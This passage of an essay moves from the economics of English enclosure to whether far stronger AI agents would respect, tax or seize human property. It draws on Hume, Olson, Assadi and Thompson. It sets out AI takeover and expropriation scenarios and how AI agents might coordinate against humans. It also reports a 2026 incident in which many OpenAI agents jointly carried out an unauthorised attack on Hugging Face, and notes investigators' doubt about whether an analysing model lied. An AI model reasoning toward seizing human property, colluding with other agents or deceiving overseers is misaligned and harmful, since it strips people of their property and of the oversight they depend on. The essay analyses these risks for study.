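In *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, Jane Humphries (1990) estimated what the common had been worth to working people. She used the prices at which villagers traded common rights or gathered goods, and the market prices of similar goods where there was no such trade. She concluded that historians had greatly underestimated the value of these rights. Women and children did most of the grazing and gathering, so enclosure took away much of what they contributed to the family's income and left the whole family more dependent on wages, mostly the husband's.

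The cow was the most valuable part of this, and some writers of the time thought that one cow brought in up to half a labourer's yearly wage. Elaine Tan, in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* (2002), thinks this is far too high because about a third of cows failed to produce a calf each year, and a cow gives no milk without a calf. Tan estimates a profit of £2.48 a year per cow. On that figure, a labourer who had to give up the cow lost nearly seven weeks' wages, or 14% of a year's income. The estimate is rough because calving records are scattered and the one-third figure is a rule of thumb.

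Tan also explains why many villagers who received land stopped keeping cows anyway. At Baldon, in Oxfordshire, cottagers still had two to four acres each, but no cows. A cow needs a bull to produce a calf, and few small owners could afford one. Before enclosure, the village made a large landowner provide a bull for everyone's cows, free of charge. In 1740, Robert Ekins was fined 13 shillings and 4 pence for failing to put a bull and a boar on the common, a duty that came with his land. Enclosure ended these duties, so cottagers had to hire a bull for a short visit, which was less likely to produce a calf. Tan calculates that the expected profit from a cow fell by about half.

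Higher rents on enclosed land could make up for this, but only for people who received enough of it. Tan estimates that an owner needed about 3.4 acres for each cow kept and 6.4 acres for each cow given up. Most people with recognised rights received two or three acres at best, and more commonly less than one. The commissioners could compensate people for the grass but not for the village bull, which had value only because of the rules about sharing it. The translator's shares similarly depend on registers, brokers and courts that she does not own.

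It is less certain how many labourers had a cow to lose. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) studied ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and found that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure, so losing such rights could not have made them dependent on wages. But ten settlements are a small sample, and the argument is mainly about pasture for cows. Families without a cow could still have gathered fuel and fallen grain before enclosure. Enclosure probably hurt a minority of labourers badly and a larger number in smaller ways.

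### Whether enclosure made farming more productive

Supporters of enclosure said it would produce more food. A simple comparison of enclosed and open parishes cannot test this, because landowners chose whether to apply for an Act. Many of those who didn't apply had already enclosed much of their land privately and had less to gain.

Heldring and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in how readily MPs approved Bills. For each parish, they calculated the share of petitions that had succeeded among the 350 nearest other parishes, whose petitions would mostly have gone before the same local MPs. If this success rate was unrelated to the quality of a parish's farmland, parishes with a high rate should differ from the rest only in being more likely to get an Act. Economists call such a measure an instrumental variable.

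Heldring and colleagues applied the method to about 3,600 parishes, 1,163 of which had enclosed by Act, using wheat yields from surveys made around 1836. They estimated that enclosure by Act raised yields by about 45%, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 8% to 82%. That figure applies only to parishes where MPs' attitudes could have changed the decision. The average effect across all parishes was 75% to 78% smaller, or about 10%. When the researchers excluded more than about 100 of the nearest parishes from the success rate, the estimate fell towards zero. This could be because distant parishes had different MPs, or because local farming conditions explain part of the result.

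They also compared rents on charity-owned plots before and after enclosure, and found that rents rose by about 25%. If land earned 30% of national income, this implies a productivity gain of about 7.5%.

The economic historian Robert Allen had found much less. In 1982 he compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes. Allen later estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by only 1.9%. But rents had risen, so he concluded that enclosure mainly moved income to landowners. Critics distrust Young's sample because, apart from the clue that he met the farmers at York races, nobody knows how he chose the farms.

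This evidence suggests that enclosure raised output in many parishes, though probably by much less than 45% on average. The evidence that it made landholding more unequal is more consistent. Heldring and colleagues find that the Gini coefficient for land values rose by 0.22 in parishes that enclosed, compared with an average coefficient of 0.74.

### Wages after enclosure

Two participants in the online debate drew opposite lessons from this history. One said the English elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country to enrich itself, and that a growing economy was little consolation to the newly poor. The other replied that England later led the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised living standards for all classes, and that enclosure probably helped by making food more plentiful. The first answered that people who lost their land mostly stayed poor until they died, whatever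 happened to others later.

The first claim overstates how many people lost out and how deliberate their losses were. Plenty of labourers had little common land to lose, and landowners wanted higher rents. But the point about timing is sound. *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen, 2005) finds that British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. A labourer who lost his grazing at 25 in 1800 would have been 65 before wages began to catch up, and many labourers died before that age.

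Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Enclosure was at most one of several causes, since the population was also growing fast and Britain was at war with France for much of the time up to 1815.

Nicholas Crafts disputes part of Allen's account. He finds that labour's share of national income changed little, because wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, though they grew more slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought. On this view, food and other necessities became more expensive relative to the goods workers made, and employers did not take a larger share of income. Workers were under financial pressure in both accounts, but Crafts's is closer to the danger that the translator's living costs will rise faster than her income.

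Real wages later recovered, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen attributes the recovery to the growth of capital. New technology created a demand for machines and raised profits, much of which owners invested. By the middle of the century they had built up as much capital as the technology required, and from then on wages rose in line with productivity.

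This recovery depended heavily on demand for human labour, because new cotton mills and railways needed people to run them. If AI systems could run them, more investment could pay for more AI labour instead, and the English example would be no reason to expect wages to recover after a few decades.

Some improvements did not come through the labour market. Cheap grain from America helped anyone with money to spend, including pensioners. The state also supported some people without work, but poor relief was only about 2% of national income in the early nineteenth century, and Parliament made it much harsher in 1834, partly because ratepayers complained of the cost. Working men gained the vote in stages from 1867, which gave them some power to demand better treatment. By then employers also needed their labour, so it's hard to say how much they would have achieved with the vote alone.

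Growth also probably did not require so much hardship. Humphries cites a calculation by the economist Nick von Tunzelmann suggesting that a less brutal pace of enclosure would not have slowed growth significantly. If so, landowners could have compensated the cottagers better or given them more time, and later generations would have been about as rich. Parliament required neither, and the cottagers had no power to insist.

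One participant in the debate argued that such reforms usually create far more winners than losers. The other replied that this could also be true of AI, if a trillion AI systems and a handful of humans won and most humans lost.

Tan's figures show roughly how much the labour market mattered. The cow was worth about £14 for every £100 of a labourer's wages, so a 14% rise in wages made up for losing it, and by 1900 wages had risen by many times that. But if wages had fallen by two-thirds, as they do in one of Korinek and Suh's models of full automation, the labourer would have had £33 to live on without the cow and £47 with it.

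## Whether AI agents would respect human property in order to keep their own

The landowners who enclosed English villages ended customs that cottagers had relied on for generations, and their own estates were no less secure afterwards. If AI agents could treat human property the same way, self-interest would not stop them. But some writers expect AI agents to be more careful, because they would need property rights among themselves. An agent that helped to rob humans would have to worry that it might be robbed next. This argument doesn't assume that AI agents like people or need their work, so it would apply to the translator's property even if she had nothing to offer them.

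### Property as a convention

The argument builds on the idea that property is a convention, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. The philosopher David Hume set out this idea in 1740 in *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*. Two men in a rowing boat pull together without promising each other anything, because neither gets anywhere unless the other pulls too. Hume thought people came to respect one another's belongings in the same way. A farmer leaves his neighbour's grain alone because he expects the neighbour to do the same, and people gradually learn from experience what happens when they break the rule.

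On this account, people need property only when goods are scarce and easy to take, and when people care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers. Nobody owns the air, because there is enough for everyone, and close friends often don't mind which of them owns what.

In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith studied a similar rule with a mathematical game. Two animals want a territory worth 10 points, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each wins half the time and the loser loses 30 points from injury, so each averages −10. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, they share the territory and get 5 each.

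Suppose all the animals follow the rule that the possessor fights and the challenger yields. An animal that is the possessor half the time averages 5 points, and nobody gets hurt. One that always fights gets 10 as possessor and −10 as challenger, an average of zero. One that never fights averages 2.5. So no animal gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it.

The opposite rule, under which the possessor gives way, would also be stable. The economist Robert Sugden, who applied such games to human society in the 1980s, argued that people tend to settle on respecting possession because everyone can easily see who holds what. This makes the rule a focal point, meaning that people choose it over other possible rules because it stands out to all of them.

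The rule works only if fighting is costly enough for both sides. Suppose the challenger is stronger and wins a fraction p of its fights. If it attacks a possessor who always fights back, it gets on average

10 × p − 30 × (1 − p)

The challenger gains on average from attacking whenever it wins more than three-quarters of its fights. A challenger that wins nine times out of ten gains an average of 6 points per attack, and a superintelligent agent that never lost would gain 10.

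In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among people but are too weak to retaliate if mistreated. He thought humane people would treat these creatures gently, but that the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Humans would be in the same position among far stronger AI agents, and human property would depend on the agents' kindness, which in practice means on their alignment.

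Hume also noticed that a weak group can be safer when the strong are divided. He thought men could keep women from owning anything if they stayed united, but that women usually managed to break up the alliance. He was too optimistic about England, where coverture still gave husbands control of most of their wives' property. The modern arguments nevertheless depend on the possibility that AI agents would be divided too, with conflicting interests that keep them from acting together.

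### Shared law or shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values with them. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where she could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery, rather than judge countries by how their residents answered a survey about values. Similarly, he argued, people should want robots to be skilled and law-abiding, like good immigrants, as long as the robots are not vastly more capable than people.

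Once people have few skills to sell, Hanson continued, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to, and it matters most that the inhabitants respect a retiree's property. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, he expected human savings to buy a comfortable but not central place in the robots' world.

The researcher Katja Grace largely agreed, mainly because rules are easier to check than values. A more intelligent agent's behaviour is hard to predict, so it is hard to tell whether the agent has the values it is supposed to have. Inspectors can check whether an ordinary company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, but even there they can hardly establish whether its break policy is the best one by some widely shared set of values.

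Grace acknowledged that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Grace also acknowledged that if a single AI quickly became powerful enough to control everything, its values would matter most, because nobody else could enforce a rule against it.

Agents still need a reason to follow a rule that people can check. Grace pointed out that companies obey rules because of incentives, but human police and courts might have little to threaten a superintelligent agent with. Hanson describes a possible incentive in a later piece, *Chalmers Reply #2*, which responds to a paper on superintelligence by the philosopher David Chalmers. He suggests that older generations rely on retirement and bequest contracts, and that courts enforce these as strictly as any others. Later generations, including AI systems, would then hesitate to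 break them for fear that contract law in general would unravel.

Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those AIs built, would always have good values. Hanson thinks strict contract enforcement is much easier to achieve, though he accepts that it might not work in every scenario.

AI agents could use the law to dispossess people even if they kept every contract. One reader of Hanson's reply imagined 100 trillion AI entities voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise everyone who already needed oxygen, but newcomers would have to buy it at the market price. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out the wealth people already held. Neither step would require breaking a contract, so a fear of undermining contract law might not prevent either.

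### Why an AI agent might fear being next

Guive Assadi makes the most detailed version of the deterrence argument in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and so benefits when AI development goes ahead. That interest is a reason to examine his assumptions closely, but not to dismiss them.

Assadi assumes that many AI agents will exist, with different levels of ability, and that they will be able to own property, which would require a change in the law. These agents would need secure property for the same reasons that people do. Ownership settles who may use a thing, so nobody has to go door to door each evening looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort. In Assadi's example, a restaurant owner might not bother to clean the floors if somebody could take the restaurant tomorrow.

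Assadi doesn't think respect for property is a human instinct. Hunter-gatherers own very little, and a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills can expect ridicule, then ostracism, and perhaps eventually murder. If large economies need property regardless of their members' nature, AI agents would need it too. But hunter-gatherers also show that groups can adopt other rules when those suit them better. Hunters share meat because luck in hunting varies so much, and AI agents might likewise find an arrangement among themselves that leaves humans out.

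The next step of the argument is that seizing human property would give every AI agent a reason to doubt that its own property is safe. An agent might then spend more on guarding what it owns and invest less in anything that others could take. Even an agent sure of its own safety would be worse off, because the others would work and invest less and there would be less for it to buy. If the agents expected to lose more this way than they could take from humans, they would leave human property alone.

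This reasoning does not depend on humans producing anything. Assadi contrasts it with an earlier argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who assume that AI systems will want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres.

The agents' goals also matter less than one might expect. AI safety researchers often discuss an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi thinks that even this AI might prefer to work and buy paperclips with its wages, because a revolt could fail and leave it with no paperclips. He makes an exception for agents whose goal is to hurt people.

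### How much the agents would have to lose

Fear that their own property would be seized next could stop AI agents from taking human property, but only if humans own little enough. Suppose the world contains 100 units of wealth, and seizing human property would lower the value of everything that AI agents already own by 2%. If humans own 1 unit, the agents would gain 1 and lose 2% of their 99 units, or 1.98, so they are better off leaving it alone. If humans own 20 units, the agents would gain 20 and lose only 2% of 80, or 1.6, so they would profit from the seizure.

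In general, the agents gain from a seizure if

h > d × (100 − h)

where h is the number of units that humans own and d the fraction by which the agents' own wealth falls. With a 2% fall, humans are safe only if they own slightly less than 2 units. To protect 20 units, the fall would have to be at least 25%.

So this protection works best when humans own very little of the world's wealth, but today they own all of it. In the earlier example, in which humans started with 90% and spent 3% of their wealth a year, their share would take about 200 years to fall below 2%. Until then, people would need some other protection. For example, AI agents might still be too weak to win a conflict with humans, or might still depend on factories and courts that humans ran. Humans with a 2% share would not necessarily be poor, though, if the world had become much richer by then.

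The calculation also treats the AI agents as a single party. Suppose one agent owns 10 units and takes the last human unit for itself. It gains 1 and loses only 0.2, while the other agents lose 1.78 between them and gain nothing. The robber profits even though AI agents as a group lose overall. The others would have good reason to stop it, but each would prefer that another agent did the work. The translator would then need AI agents to maintain something like a police force, because each agent's own caution would not be enough protection.

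Assadi mentioned such policing in an interview with Daniel Filan, published as *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, worried about a chain reaction. Each agent might have only a 0.5% chance of ever seizing anything, but once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 agents deciding independently, the chance that at least one would seize something is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning.

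The 2% loss is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on what AI agents concluded from a seizure. If they all believed that nobody would ever take property from anyone but humans, their own wealth would not lose value, and they would gain by taking even the last unit humans owned. Assadi's argument therefore depends on AI agents seeing the seizure of human property as a threat to their own.

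### Alaska, Soviet Russia and Japan

Assadi illustrates how this fear works among people by asking why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska. He puts the state's wealth at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property. American households own more than $160 trillion, so taking Alaska would make the others only about 0.6% richer, and even a slight loss of confidence in property could cost them more.

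But other Americans have reasons to leave Alaskans alone. Many have friends or relatives there, and most would think it wrong to rob them. Filan adds that Alaskans own a lot of guns and would fight back, and that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI agent might not see itself in the same position as a human. Assadi told him that he meant Alaska as a hypothetical example, not as evidence.

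Assadi offers War Communism as evidence. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and suppressed private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

A civil war was fought through most of these years, and the country had just fought the First World War. Assadi mentions both but doesn't try to separate their effects from those of the policy. Fighting cut factories off from coal and oil, and armies took horses and men from the farms. The economy recovered after Lenin returned to private trade in 1921, but most of the fighting had also ended by then, so the recovery doesn't show how much harm the policy had done. The seizures probably still did serious damage, since a peasant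 who expects soldiers to take his surplus grain has little reason to grow any.

However, the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone, including the people who grew the food. AI agents that took property only from unproductive humans could do far less economic damage.

Some of what happened in Russia supports Assadi. In 1917 and 1918 peasants seized the estates of the nobility, and many of them may have thought only landlords had anything to fear. The new government soon began taking the peasants' grain, and from 1929 Stalin forced most of them to give up their land to collective farms.

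Japan's land reform turned out very differently. In the late 1940s, under American occupation, the government bought roughly a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants. It had fixed the price before a severe inflation, so the payments were worth very little. Many of the landlords were rentiers, as humans would be in Assadi's scenario. The new owners kept their farms, and the economy grew rapidly for the next two decades. Japanese investors do not seem to have concluded that their factories would be taken next. So a government can take property from one group of rentiers without destroying everyone else's confidence in their own property, provided people believe it will stop there.

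### Whether AI agents could cut off only the useless

AI agents might believe that a seizure of property would stop at humans if there were an obvious reason to single humans out. Filan suggests that usefulness could be that reason. If the weakest agents did simple work, stronger agents did harder work, and humans did nothing, the agents could rob the humans and spare everyone who still did something useful. Even the weakest agents could then feel safe.

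Assadi replies that newer systems will eventually displace the weakest agents too, leaving them with savings and no job. Like workers who expect to become pensioners, these agents would therefore use what influence they had to oppose a rule that let others take property from anyone whose labour was no longer useful.

How strongly AI agents opposed a seizure of human property would depend on how much they cared about the future. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today. Suppose an agent has 100 units saved and expects newer agents to displace it in ten years. Joining a seizure would give it 1 extra unit to use today, but would raise the chance that it loses its savings once it is obsolete by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 5 units ten years from now.

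With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the agent values that loss at 5 × 0.9^10, or about 1.7 units today, so it refuses to join. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loss is worth about 0.5 units today, and it joins. Even with a factor of 0.9, it would join if it expected to stay useful for another thirty years. The prospect of becoming obsolete therefore protects humans only if AI agents are patient enough or expect newer systems to replace them fairly soon.

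Some agents might never expect to become obsolete, because AI progress could reach a limit. Filan can imagine this happening, though he thinks it plausible that progress will continue long after humans have stopped being useful. Assadi answers that demand would still change, so the agents that were best at making one year's fashionable bracelets might not be the best at making the next year's.

Agents might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why humans couldn't do the same. Filan suspects this would be harder for humans, because AI developers can design a system to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain that way. He is probably right, at least about people as they are now. An agent could also build a successor with the same goals and give it everything it owned. The agent would then have much less reason to care what happened to obsolete agents.

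For agents that would always be the strongest, Assadi falls back on the threat of what he calls a general strike. In Filan's version, the strongest agents make up 60% of the workforce and weaker agents the other 40%. If the strongest agents robbed humans, the weaker agents might fear for their own savings and refuse to work for the same wages. The strongest would survive, but higher labour costs could make the robbery unprofitable.

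Filan objects that the strongest agents could also take over the weaker agents' computers and run more copies of themselves there. Human conquerors have never been able to replace a defeated people with copies of themselves. Assadi replies that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so agents about to lose everything could wreck the data centre they ran on and leave nothing to steal. Small, cheap models may also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest agents would only have to rebuild them.

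Nobody knows how well future AI agents will protect their hardware, and both men treat the question as open. But the strike would help the translator only if the weaker agents saw the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be robbed too. If the strongest agents could reassure them, for example by signing long contracts with them first, the weaker agents might have no reason to strike.

### A single dominant AI

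Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail. In the first, one AI becomes so much more capable than everyone else that it can do everything it needs by itself. It would have no trading partners to scare away and no rivals that could rob it later, so it would lose nothing by taking human property.

This could happen if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, research by AI systems improves the software fast enough for each doubling to arrive sooner than the last, while progress slows down if r is below 1.

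He thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1, and calls the estimates extremely noisy. But past progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a very rapid takeoff, there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AI systems would have to generate all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5% to 10%, a personal judgement rather than a result of the model.

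Assadi expects a gradual change because AI abilities are uneven. A system can solve olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at errands that most adults find easy, so humans and AI systems would have to work together for years. During that time, AI agents would build up their wealth under human property law and come to depend on that law. Epoch AI's finding that top models still fell short as employees in late 2026 is consistent with this view, but it does not show how long the cooperation would last.

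He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5% to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a rapid takeover by one AI or by a tightly coordinated group. He also thinks a single AI pulling ahead slowly, or twenty doing so quickly, would be worse than many AIs advancing gradually.

### AI agents that coordinate much better than people

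The argument also fails if AI agents can agree to rob humans and be certain that they will never rob one another. Bargaining theory gives two main reasons why even rational parties fail to reach such agreements. They may be unable to prove what they can do without giving away an advantage, or to commit to keeping a promise.

Some writers expect AI agents to solve both problems by showing one another their source code. Assadi doubts this would be enough, because neural networks are nearly as hard to read as brains, even for the systems that run on them. AI agents might jointly build a "treaty bot", another AI whose only purpose is to enforce their agreement. But one party could hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might not be able to inspect it properly. The agreement would also have to bind stronger agents created later.

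Filan thinks AI agents may find ways to coordinate that people can't understand. Language let humans cooperate in ways no other animal can, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further advance of that size were possible. For example, an agent might accurately simulate a possible partner to find out in advance whether the partner would cheat.

Assadi compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's legal structures or software, but the company doesn't seize his stall, because both are subject to the same property law. If some AI agents made a further leap in capability, those left behind would also have reason to fear that their property would be seized next.

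The comparison is reassuring about differences in skill but less so about differences in power. Amazon does not control the police, and its managers could go to prison if they robbed the ice cream seller. If AI agents ran the courts and the police, they would face such a penalty only if other AI agents imposed it.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to work together, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Mother Jones's *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) was struck by how far the agents put the group's efforts above their individual goals.

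AI agents might not each look after themselves first. Hume wrote that people who cared as much about everyone else as about themselves would never have thought of property. Copies of one model that all pursue the same goal could be in that position. A million of them might then count as one party, and an economy with millions of AI agents might contain only a few parties with separate interests. If one of those parties grew much stronger than the rest, it would be in nearly the same situation as a single dominant AI.

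The attack is much weaker evidence about whether different AIs would cooperate. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, identifies one internal OpenAI model as the main participant and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second OpenAI model. The agents were trying to pass similar tests and had no property to divide or lose. Agents from rival developers, each with its own wealth, would have much more reason to distrust one another. The investigators also relied heavily on the second model to analyse the records, and Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

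### A rule that only AI agents may own property

AI agents could take human property without extraordinary coordination if they could all settle on the rule that AI agents may own property and humans may not. This is Assadi's third exception, and he considers it unlikely. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and very few lead to extermination. He sees no reason why a conflict would set all AIs against all humans. Alliances could include both, and once humans no longer mattered economically, the important conflicts might be between groups of AI agents.

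He adds that AI agents would be more likely to unite against humans if humans kept them as slaves. He names colonial Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He thinks the danger is greatest when a separate and far more powerful society arrives suddenly.

But a rule can become a focal point simply because the distinction it draws is easy to see, and few distinctions would be easier to see than the one between humans and AI agents. An agent might worry about a rule that allowed property to be taken from the useless, since it may become useless one day. It could still accept a rule that allowed property to be taken only from humans, because it will never become human.

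Property laws have protected some people while excluding others. In 1913 California barred immigrants who could not become citizens from owning farmland, a law aimed mainly at Japanese farmers. It stayed in force for almost forty years, and white landowners had no reason to think they would lose their own land rights next, because the law did not apply to them.

Assadi appeals to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for his lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi expects AI agents to learn in advance that persecution of one group can spread to others. The Nazis' persecution did spread, but for years they took the homes and businesses of German Jews while most other Germans went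 on working, saving and investing. Many of those Germans bought the stolen property cheaply.

AI agents might reason better than those Germans, and they would know this history. But they would have to judge whether the rule against humans was likely to spread to them, and some might correctly conclude that it was not.

The rule would be harder to adopt if human and AI property were closely linked. Suppose an AI agent has lent the translator $100,000 and can sell her flat if she doesn't repay. If other agents seize the flat, the lender may lose its money, so it has a reason to defend her ownership. The other agents could remove that reason by promising to repay her debt. If the land under the flat had become valuable, this would cost them far less than the flat was worth.

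## Whether a far stronger AI would take everything or only a part

Far stronger AI agents with no fear of being robbed themselves might still leave people something, because people who keep part of what they make go on making more. Many rulers who answered to nobody taxed their subjects for generations and never took everything at once. But this incentive would not necessarily lead an AI to spare someone like the translator, who no longer makes anything.

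### Roving and settled bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry from a village and leaves, so he doesn't care whether the villagers plant again. A stationary bandit controls the village permanently and keeps other bandits out. If he took everything this year, the villagers would have little reason to grow a surplus next year, so he collects more over time by taxing part of each harvest.

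Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated a roving one known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A ruler who receives a share of his subjects' income has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in their prosperity. If he takes a third of all income, he gains from building a $1 million road if it raises total income by more than $3 million. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

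The settled bandit still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further rise would discourage so much work that he collected less. He may go back to acting like a roving bandit if he expects to lose power soon. If a farm worth $100,000 pays $10,000 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last three years can collect $30,000 by taxing it or $100,000 by seizing it. Olson adds that nobody can fully trust an autocrat's promise not to seize property, because no judge can overrule the autocrat.

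In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that settled rulers behave like profit-maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao. Both held power for decades and caused famines that killed millions of the people who grew their food. This is a serious objection to Olson's account of human rulers, but it has less force against an AI that wants only paperclips, which would use terror or seek prestige only if that got it more paperclips.

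### When people can punish an AI or leave it

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent agent. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He works through four games, each of which puts people in a weaker position than the last. He only ranks the payoffs, so the figures below are invented to fit his rankings.

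When people can still punish theft, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying, gains 100 from unpunished theft, and loses 50 if it steals and people punish it. People lose 100 if they let a theft stand. If they would lose 30 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and the AI expects this and buys. If they would lose 120, they will let the theft stand, so the AI steals.

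Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some thefts because punishing them would not be worth it. For example, a government might fight for its power stations but not for one translator's flat. But governments often prosecute petty thieves at a loss to deter others, and a game played only once leaves out this deterrence.

In the next game, which repeats every period, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move. The AI can buy, steal everything or skim (take only part of the zinc). People then decide whether to stay or move some of their production to a rival, and Thompson assumes that they leave for good if the AI ever steals everything. Skimming brings the AI less than stealing at first but more in every later period. People would rather accept skimming than move, so a patient AI skims and they stay, while an impatient one steals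 everything.

This protection requires a rival that takes less, perhaps because it needs little zinc. It also covers only property that people can take with them. Olson notes that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, and the translator might be able to move her shares in the same way, but not her flat.

### One AI that rules alone

People cannot leave if one AI is far stronger than all the others, or if the AIs collude. Only the AI has a choice in this game, and it can buy, tax or seize everything. It never buys, because it always gains more by taxing.

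Let S be the AI's gain from seizing everything today, T its yearly gain from taxing, and s its yearly gain after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce. Let d be its yearly discount factor. In today's terms, taxing for ever is worth

T / (1 − d)

and seizing everything is worth

S + d × s / (1 − d)

Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The same condition decides whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, with s as its yearly gain after people have moved away.

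Suppose a town mines 100 units of zinc a year. The AI can seize all 100, or it can tax 40 each year and leave the miners 60. After a seizure, the miners produce so little that the AI gets only 10 a year. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes if 90 × d is at least 60, so the discount factor d must be at least 0.67. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units and seizing 190. At d = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

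Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. A discount factor of 0.67 a year requires fairly little patience, since an investor who wants a 5% annual return has a factor of about 0.95.

Even an AI that could live for ever might discount the future heavily. If it saw only a 60% chance of keeping control for another year, its effective discount factor would be 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, and it would seize everything. This could happen if it expected people to switch it off or a newer system to displace it. High returns on its own investments would have a similar effect. If the AI could turn zinc into robot factories that doubled in number every year, 100 units today would be worth 200 next year, and its discount factor would be only 0.5. The AI would therefore be most tempted to seize everything while the AI economy was growing very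 fast.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more. Olson's doubt about autocrats' promises applies here too. The AI would have to prove that it could not change the rules later, because no human court could enforce them.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest game gives the AI only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak control over the same people. Taxing would make no sense, since the AI would gain nothing by preserving people's future output. People move first this time, and choose between mining a lot of zinc to sell and mining only enough for themselves. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. It might gain 100 from stealing a large stock, 5 from trading, 4 from ignoring people and working on something else, and 2 from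 stealing a small stock.

If people mined a lot of zinc, the AI would steal all of it. They expect this, so they mine only what they need. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying in advance and waiting for people to mine it. It does so if its discount factor over the wait is at least 4/5, and otherwise ignores the people. People deliver the promised zinc because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. Thompson adapted this game from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

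If the AI is patient, people get the best payoff available to them, although Thompson says they are worse off than under an AI that taxes them. The game ends once they deliver, so it does not consider whether the AI might take its payment back. The arrangement also protects only what people have not yet produced. The AI cannot steal zinc that is still in the ground unless it can mine it, but the translator's flat already exists and she cannot withhold it.

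### If the AI gains more without people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But he also assumes that people's output matters to the AI, which means that T is larger than s in the game where one AI rules alone. Without that assumption, even a perfectly patient AI would seize everything.

Suppose the AI replaces the town's miners with simple machines. These also produce 100 units of zinc a year, but they cost only 50 to buy, power and repair, whereas the miners kept 60. The AI then gets 50 a year after the seizure, compared with 40 from taxing. The condition becomes 50 × d ≥ 60, so d must be at least 1.2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. This example falls outside Thompson's assumptions, but it follows naturally from the premise that AI labour will replace human labour in nearly all work.

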